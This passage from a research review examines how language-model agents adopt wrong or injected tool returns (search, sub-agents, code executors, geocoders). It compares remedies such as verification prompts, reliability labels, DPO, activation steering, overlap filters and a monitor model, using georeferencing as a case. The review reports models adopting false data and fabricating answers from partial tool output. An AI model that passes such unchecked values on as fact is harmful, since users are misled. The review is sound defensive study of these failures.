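| Overreliance | neither change is made, or only slightly after both |

Evidence of overreliance would be most convincing for places the model draws well without coordinates. If the researchers chose those places from the same run they used as the baseline, they would favour places where the model had guessed luckily, so they would need one no-tool run to select the places and another for the comparison.

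They could also deliberately shift one centre, such as Iran's. If the box's edge moves by the same amount, the model is copying the number, regardless of the reasoning it writes out.

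## Trials of ways to reduce the damage

A trial of a remedy needs to measure both how many wrong answers the remedy prevents when tool outputs are bad and how many right answers it loses when they are good. Both measurements are needed because a model that ignored its tools would never adopt a wrong value from them, but would also lose the correct values.

Let f be the share of runs with a bad return. If a remedy prevents b wrong answers per hundred of those runs and loses c right answers per hundred of the others, it helps overall when

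f × b > (1 − f) × c, or f > c / (b + c)

A remedy that prevents 10 wrong answers per 100 bad tool returns but loses 1 right answer per 100 good ones improves overall accuracy only if more than about 9% of returns are bad. If it loses 5 right answers instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 33%. This calculation gives equal weight to avoiding a wrong answer and losing a right one, which a hospital might not accept.

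### Prompts that ask the model to check

Yang and colleagues tried three extra instructions on six models. Under the compare prompt, the model had to compare the tool return with its prior knowledge before answering. Under the verify prompt, it had to make a different follow-up call if the return conflicted with that knowledge. Under the disclose prompt, it had to report conflicting claims to the user and explain its choice. The table shows average adoption of plausible wrong returns and average accuracy on correct returns, both in percent.

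| Prompt | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Code executor: adoption | Code executor: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 94.2 | 39.0 | 68.1 | 40.2 | 99.8 |
| Compare | 67.6 | 90.9 | 29.3 | 63.7 | 31.2 | 100.0 |
| Verify | 70.0 | 94.2 | 35.2 | 69.9 | 30.4 | 99.9 |
| Disclose | 72.0 | 93.3 | 38.0 | 66.4 | 38.6 | 99.9 |

The verify prompt lowered adoption with all three tools, with almost no loss of accuracy. The compare prompt lowered it further for search and summaries, but accuracy when the returns were correct fell by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

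In search, nearly all of that loss came from Qwen3 30B, whose accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models lost 0.1 points on average. Qwen3 30B probably skipped many searches, since it received the injected answer in 90% of runs with the original prompt but only 49% with the compare prompt. If it had searched for half of the questions and answered the rest at its no-tool accuracy of 42.3%, it would have scored about 66%, not far from the actual 71.5%.

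A prompt can also look more effective than it is if it changes how often a model searches. With the compare prompt, GPT-5.4 mini's adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1%, but the prompt also led it to receive the wrong answer on 85 more questions, and it adopted that answer on 13 of them. On the 316 questions where it received the wrong answer under both prompts, adoption fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%.

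By this comparison, search adoption across all six models fell by 5.3 points with the compare prompt and 4.0 points with the verify prompt. By the formula above, the compare prompt would have a net benefit in search only if more than 38% of returns were bad, although without Qwen3 30B the threshold would be about 2%. The verify prompt did not measurably reduce search accuracy.

The best prompt also depends on the model. With the code executor, the verify prompt reduced GPT-5.4 nano's adoption rate by 29 points, and the compare prompt reduced it by 7. For GPT-5.4 mini, the reductions were 7 and 25 points, respectively. Neither prompt helped Gemma 4 31B with this tool, so developers would have to test the wording on their own model.

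The compare prompt, which asks a model to check a tool's return against its prior knowledge, works best when the model already knows something about the subject. For summaries of nineteenth-century novels, the prompt lowered adoption of errors from 33.0% to 11.4%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct summaries from 60.0% to 49.5%. For papers published after the models' training, it lowered adoption of errors only from 58.2% to 54.1%.

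The search test may understate how much verification can help, because follow-up queries also returned altered results. On the real web, follow-up queries could sometimes find the right answer.

Adoption is also a poor measure of how well the disclose prompt works, because an answer that uses the wrong value but warns the user still counts as an adoption, even though the warning gives the user a reason to check.

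### Labels on the tool return

A search provider could instead label its results. Yang and colleagues tested reliability labels and found that, on matched questions, a "low" label reduced adoption by 4.0 points compared with no label, while a "high" label made no clear difference. They also tested labels that named a source. Adoption rates were similar across sources, at 72.4% for Wikipedia, 72.2% for Reuters, 72.0% for Reddit and 71.1% for X.

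The prompt included an instruction to consider these labels. Without that instruction, none of the labels had a statistically significant effect on average. A developer who adds a precision field to a tool's output should therefore also tell the model how to use it.

The trial measured only the benefit of the labels, because they appeared only on altered results. A real provider would sometimes label a good result "low", and the trial doesn't show how many right answers would be lost because of this.

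### Training and steering

Yang and colleagues also tested four training recipes on three open models:

- Supervised fine-tuning used 194 successful runs with correct returns.
- A second version added 64 runs in which a model had resisted a wrong return.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 327 pairs of responses to the same wrong return and trained the model to prefer the one that resisted it.
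- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded correct answers whether the return was right or wrong.

The table shows changes from the untrained model, in points. The first number in each cell is the change in accuracy when returns are correct, and the second is the change in how often the model adopts wrong returns.

| Training | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B |
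|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct returns | −1.2, −1.2 | −11.0, +12.1 | −7.2, −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning with resistance added | −2.2, −4.5 | −8.9, +9.7 | −3.6, +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7, −4.8 | −0.7, −1.4 | −0.2, −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7, −2.5 | +0.2, +2.4 | 0.0, +0.8 |

Only DPO lowered adoption of wrong answers in all three models, and the drop was larger than chance would easily explain only in Qwen3 30B. Examples of resistance didn't reliably help, since GPT-OSS 20B adopted more wrong answers when given them. The training sets were small, and the DPO examples and fine-tuning runs both came from Qwen3 30B, so the results don't rule out that larger or better-matched training would work.

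A fifth method, distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's output probabilities, did worst. Gemma 4 12B's accuracy when tools returned correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, depending on the training mix, and its adoption rate rose slightly.

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it writes. The researchers took the average difference between activations after wrong and correct returns from the code executor, then added it at various strengths. Weak steering lowered Qwen3 30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with wrong returns from 23% to 29%, without reducing accuracy with correct ones. At the strongest setting, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy with correct returns fell from 100% to 10%.

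Lower adoption didn't always mean more right answers. The strongest push reduced GPT-OSS 20B's adoption from 46% to 31%, but the share of runs without a usable answer rose from 23% to 41%. For Gemma 4 31B, pushing in the opposite direction worked better, raising accuracy with wrong returns from 17% to 36% while leaving adoption about the same. That setting wasn't tested with correct returns.

### Earlier trials with disclaimers and checklists

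In 2024, Sun and colleagues tried three simpler warnings with their broken calculator. One was a disclaimer that the tool can give incorrect answers. Another added a confidence score for the result, and the third added a checklist with items such as whether the sign and the last digit were right.

The disclaimer alone raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on altered results from 23% to 53%. When the model also reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%, close to the 85% it could reach without a calculator. Without step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer didn't help Command-R, the weakest model at arithmetic, whose accuracy went from 16% to 14%.

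Neither the confidence scores nor the checklist was consistently better than the disclaimer, even though both had an unfair advantage. The researchers calculated each score from the difference between the altered result and the true answer, which no real calculator could do, and based the checklist on the kinds of error they had injected.

The warnings also led GPT-3.5 and Command-R to reject many correct results when the task was only to accept or reject each one.

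The same prompts helped less with the simulated robot. The disclaimer changed F1 scores for judging the robot's tools by −2 to +6 points, and confidence scores lowered F1 in seven of eight comparisons. The checklist helped most, raising Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the robot's planned actions from 49 to 63 when the model didn't reason step by step.

The likely reason is that a warning prompts a model to check but doesn't give it a way to do so. GPT-3.5 could check a sum by working it out again. But to judge whether a robot can pick up a pillow, a model has to estimate distances from a picture, and a warning doesn't make those estimates more accurate. The checklist added useful information, such as that the robot can't pick up objects that are too far away. Models were also supposed to accept the object detector's harmless mistakes, but they tended to reject them.

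The contrast comes partly from the scoring. The 30-point gain was in how often models gave the right answer. When models only had to accept or reject the calculator's results, without reasoning step by step, the disclaimer added 2 to 7 points, which is much closer to its effect on the robot task.

### Rejecting bad returns

A program can also filter tool results before the model receives them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared such a filter with a prompt warning that tool feedback may be unreliable. They tested both on HotpotQA with 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results corrupted. The table shows the change in F1.

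| Remedy | Model | 30% corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Qwen2.5 7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Warning | Llama 3.1 8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Filter | Qwen2.5 7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Filter | Llama 3.1 8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

Because each test mixed good and bad returns, these changes already combine the benefit and the cost.

The filter drew two returns for every query and measured their overlap:

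J = (distinct words in both returns) / (distinct words in either return)

If J was at least 0.5, the agent received the evidence. Otherwise, it received a message that there were no results.

With Qwen2.5 7B, the filter never accepted a corrupted return, but it seems to have discarded many good ones. When 30% of returns are corrupted, two independent returns are both good 49% of the time (0.7²), and the filter accepted 50.5%. For 50% and 70% corruption, the same calculation gives 25% and 9%, and the filter accepted 23% and 8%. It therefore accepted almost nothing unless both returns were good. At 30% corruption, an agent would have received good evidence from 70% of its searches without the filter and about half with it.

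The filter's perfect record also depends on faults varying between attempts. A geocoder that always resolves "Paris" to Texas would give the same wrong answer twice, so J would be 1 and the filter would accept the answer.

After a rejection, the agent has to rely on its own knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse than Qwen2.5 7B without evidence, which probably explains why the filter hurt Llama's results. The results for Qwen2.5 7B alone show a similar pattern. At 70% corruption, the filter raised success by 27.4 points on the 73 questions that the model could answer directly and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227.

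The second figure could easily be due to chance, and the results didn't consistently meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The researchers call this directional evidence that rejecting a bad tool result helps only when the model has a good fallback. In a pipeline, the fallback could also be a second geocoder or a person.

Kaynar and colleagues had a second, stronger model monitor the agent and used code to check its final answer against the tool outputs. This raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the agent received partial data, fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because an answer calculated from half the rows still matches the tool output.

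### Georeferencing with different inputs

None of these checks would have helped much in the Gulf of Oman case, because a model told to verify the coordinates of Iran's centre would have found them correct. When a value is a proxy, the pipeline has to pass on different information.

The simplest addition to the prompt is the name of the region. Fernando and colleagues asked models to locate 500 specimen descriptions from New Zealand, with and without that name. They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 local records.

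| Model and input | Within 10 km | Within 1 km | Median error (km) | Mean error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, description only | 52.0% | 6.8% | 9.12 | 476 |
| GPT-4o, with region | 54.8% | 8.4% | 8.69 | 45 |
| GPT-5, description only | 43.6% | 6.2% | 13.26 | 333 |
| GPT-5, with region | 57.4% | 8.8% | 7.81 | 51 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B, with region | 71.0% | 31.0% | 3.81 | 52 |

Naming the region reduced GPT-4o's mean error by more than 400 km but barely changed its median. A few very large errors would explain this, for example if GPT-4o had wrongly located about 12 of the 500 places in Britain, some 18,000 km away, when it wasn't given the region. Naming the region prevents that kind of mistake but does little to help the model work out what "3 km south of Coromandel" means.

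Fine-tuning improved the typical answer much more. It also removes the upstream stage, since the model goes directly from the description to coordinates and has no place centres to copy. But it needs local training data. A model trained only on Australian records made very large errors in New Zealand. Fine-tuning also did worse in the United States than GEOLocate, an older program that looks up place names and calculates distances and directions from them. GEOLocate placed 56% of records within 10 km, compared with 35% for a Mistral model trained on a similar number of records.

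A model trained on New York records had a median error of 83 metres. This is more precise than many written descriptions allow, so its training data may have included very similar records from the same sites.

Another approach gives the model a map instead of coordinates. Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones, in *Large Multi-Modal Model Cartographic Map Comprehension for Textual Locality Georeferencing* (2025), drew the named places on a map, added a labelled grid, and asked GPT-4o which cell matched the description. A map can show a lake's whole shore, whereas a pair of coordinates gives only one point in the lake. For a specimen from the north-east shore of Lake Wairarapa, about 400 metres from the water, GPT-4o chose the right cell even though the map data had no entry for the wildlife reserve named in the description.

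| Method | Mean error (km) | Within 1 km | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEOLocate | 107.23 | 16% | 52% |
| GPT-4o with region, no web search | 39.98 | 0% | 56% |
| ChatGPT with region and web search | 10.12 | 8% | 68% |
| GPT-4o with gridded map | 1.03 | 60% | 100% |

The map method's error is the distance between the centres of the chosen and correct grid cells, so choosing the correct cell counts as zero error. Measuring between the furthest corners of the two cells instead would raise the mean error to 2.16 km, still far below that of the other methods.

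However, the map itself provided much of the answer. The researchers identified the place names by hand, checked that each map contained the true location, and zoomed in manually when a long river or road would have made the map too coarse. On a map 10 km across, a program that ignored the description and always chose the middle would be off by 3.8 km on average, less than ChatGPT's 10.12 km. Without such a baseline, the study can't show how much of the gain came from reading the map.

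The test also used only 25 records. The workflow that would automatically find the place names and choose the map's scale is still a proposal, because the researchers had not built its text parser when they ran the experiment.

A map can introduce its own proxy values. Wijegunarathna and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes used the position of a place's printed label as the position of the place itself.

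### Adding an uncertainty radius

Museums already have a way to record how imprecise a point is. In the point-radius method, which dates from 2004, a location is a circle, with a point for the best estimate and a radius for the possible error. According to Wijegunarathna and colleagues, the radius depends on six things:

- the size of the named place
- the precision of any distance in the description
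- the precision of any direction
- whether the datum (the model of the Earth's shape behind the coordinates) is unknown
- the precision of the coordinates
- the scale of the map

Take a specimen from "10 km north of" a town. Suppose the town extends 3 km from its centre, the distance could be off by 1 km, and "north" could mean anything between north-west and north-east. The point goes 10 km due north of the centre. The specimen could have come from as far as 14 km from the centre, at 45 degrees to that line, so by the law of cosines the radius is

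√(10² + 14² − 2 × 10 × 14 × cos 45°) ≈ 9.9 km

The possible error is almost as large as the distance in the description, even before counting error from the datum, the coordinates and the map. The coordinates alone would not show how large the error could be. Applying the method by hand is slow, taking 5 to 15 minutes per record according to a study that Fernando and colleagues cite.

Darwin Core, the standard format for sharing biodiversity records, has a field called coordinateUncertaintyInMeters, which gives the radius of the smallest circle around the coordinates that contains the whole location. Museums leave it empty if they don't know the uncertainty, and zero is not a valid value. If the Kansas farm's coordinates had included this field, the radius would have been thousands of kilometres.

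Fernando and colleagues used shared records of this kind but took only the description, coordinates, country and region from each. Their models therefore learned to give a point without a radius, and the scoring treated every recorded point as exact.

### Proposals without a trial

Extents are the most direct remedy for the oversized regions. A radius for Iran's centre would be more than 1,000 km, which would show that the point shouldn't be treated as a border but wouldn't show where the coast is. A bounding box would give Iran's southern limit, at about 25°N. If Llama 70B had used that limit for the northern edge of the Gulf of Oman, it would have been off by about 100 km instead of 745 km.

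Developers could try this with existing tools. Google's geocoder can return a bounding box along with its precision label and partial-match flag, although it has no field for an error radius in metres. But Masis and O'Connor tested only centres, so we don't know whether boxes would improve the predicted regions. The experiment with reliability labels suggests that the prompt should also explain what the box is for.

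Passing several candidate locations to the next stage would help with ambiguous place names. GEOLocate already ranks several possible locations for each description, but both georeferencing studies kept only the first. LProp, which passes weighted candidate answers between stages, improved accuracy on text questions, but its tests didn't include a geocoder.

A program could also do the geometry. The language model would turn "10 km north of the town" into a place, a distance and a direction, and the program would calculate the point and its radius. Fernando and colleagues found some indirect support for this when they removed the distances from 59 descriptions. GPT-4o's answers became more accurate, which suggests that it wasn't using the distances well.

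The program's rules would still need testing, since Laparra and Bethard's handwritten grammar also produced regions that were too large. A trial of any of these designs should include places like the Strait of Hormuz, whose centre is a good proxy for the gulf's western edge, because a change that improves answers about Iran could worsen answers about those places.
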